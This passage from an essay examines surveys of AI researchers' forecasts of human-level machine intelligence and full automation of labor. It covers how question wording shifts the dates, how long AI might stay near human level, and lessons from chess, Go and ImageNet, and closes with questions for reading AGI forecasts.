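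*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former employee of AI Impacts, points out an inconsistency in researchers' forecasts. Researchers expected high level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that are better than people at every task, before they expected AI to do one of the specific tasks in the survey. They expected AI to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers even later, after it could do all of those specific tasks. The essay's best guess is that researchers took "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, which leaves out the vague responsibilities in many jobs. The distinction matters for the argument about AI improving itself, because a machine that can't do an AI researcher's job can't take over AI research.

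Other explanations seem weaker. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but probably few respondents expected a disaster that would delay automation by decades. Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and considered how long employers would take to replace every worker. Others may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. If so, they expected robots to take more than fifty years to match human hands, even with help from very capable AI.

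The form of the question can shift the date even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years.

The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability of full automation at dates up to 50 years ahead, and their median answer for the 50-year mark was 10%. To get a single forecast, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Much of the forecast out to 2116 is therefore extrapolation, and every curve eventually rises to 100%, even for a respondent who thinks full automation may never happen. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we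 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that opinions about full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so a date in the middle represents few people's views.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different ways of asking about the same event and combines the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes it harder to choose whichever date suits an argument, a practice that seems to be common. Of seven papers that cited a date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. But pooling doesn't show what respondents meant. Asking the same people both questions would be more informative, as would checking whether those who saw harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

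Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own field had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median field would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. However, it is much easier for a typical field to reach human level than for every field to do so. Since 2022, the HLMI date has moved 18 years earlier and the full automation date 66 years earlier, and that direction is more reliable than either date.

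Knowing when AI will reach human-level ability would not tell us when it will do most of the work. *My AI Opinions* separately estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. A forecaster who expects the ability in 2034 can therefore, without contradiction, expect most office workers to still have their jobs in 2040.

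### How long AI would stay near human level

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", so there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there, though it might still be slow around that point. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about the time between machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical human and machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

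In 2023, AI Impacts asked separate groups of about 300 researchers related questions and told them to assume HLMI would exist at some point.

| What follows HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten | 20% | 80% |

If the chance of vastly better machines rose evenly between those two points, it would reach 50% about 24 years after HLMI. That transition would be slower than Good's intelligence explosion, though the researchers didn't rule out a fast one.

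It is hard to tell from the answers how long AI would spend near human level. They measure time from the arrival of HLMI, which by definition already outperforms people at every task. AI could have spent years around human level before then, with some abilities far ahead and others behind. The end point is unclear too, because AI Impacts counted machines as vastly better if they were "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". If HLMI arrived at just under human cost and its running costs then fell a thousandfold, it would qualify without becoming more intelligent, so some respondents may have been predicting the price of computing.

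Another group considered the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Of 299 researchers, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely, so the median answer was "about even".

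Those answers predate AI agents that do a large share of AI companies' coding. In the October 2026 poll that Playtech reports, 26.2% of researchers said recursive self-improvement already exists. The description they saw was fairly loose, requiring only that a system help create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human intervention. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, and the company says this hasn't happened. Only 5.9% of the researchers thought superintelligence already existed, so many of those who see self-improvement today evidently don't think it has led to an intelligence explosion.

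The history of single tasks provides evidence that doesn't depend on opinion. Researchers at AI Impacts have collected cases of how long machines took to go from beginner to superhuman level. They estimate about half a century for chess and more than thirty years for Go. Go programs spent decades below professional level and then passed through it in less than two years. In 1998 a strong amateur gave a leading program a head start of 29 stones and still won. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

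Image recognition programs quickly crossed a different part of the range of human ability. On ImageNet, a test in which programs identify objects in photographs, a person with little practice made errors on about 12% of images and one with more practice on about 5%. The best program's error rate fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 3.6% in 2015. The choice of starting point matters a great deal, because the range from a beginner to a world champion is much wider than that from a slightly trained person to a well-trained one.

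A general system may take less time than these cases suggest. A better general AI could help with AI research, whereas a better chess program couldn't help its programmers write the next one. Go programming was also a small field with little computing power for decades, while AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars. One advance in training can improve a language model at many tasks, so each ability needn't take as long as chess did.

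Progress on single tasks can also make the transition look faster than it is. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A manager can't practise a merger that way, and may not know for years whether it was a good idea. General ability depends on the last task to be mastered. Suppose AI takes three years to go from ordinary to best human performance in each of a hundred tasks, and starts on a new task every four months. It would take 36 years to reach the best human level in all of them.

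### Reading a forecast of AGI

Five questions reveal most of what a date for AGI leaves out.

1. Which human does the machine have to match? A system that equals the median adult could still be far below the 90th-percentile professional.
2. Which tasks count? Including physical work can delay the date by years, and "every task" is much harder than "most tasks". Whether the list contains an AI researcher's whole job matters most for what happens next.
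3. What may it cost? If the system has to be cheaper than people, the forecast includes a machine advantage.
4. How fast must it work? Nobody in the table sets a minimum speed, so none of the dates tells us when a machine would think a hundred times as fast as a person.
5. Does it work with or without human help? A system that needs an expert to choose its tasks and correct its mistakes can make that expert much more productive, but it can't replace the expert.

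The headline "AI researchers expect AGI by 2042" omits the probability and what the machines would have to do. In December 2024, a sample of published AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 unaided machines could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers, with no requirement for speed. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about every occupation instead, and gave a 50% chance by 2098.
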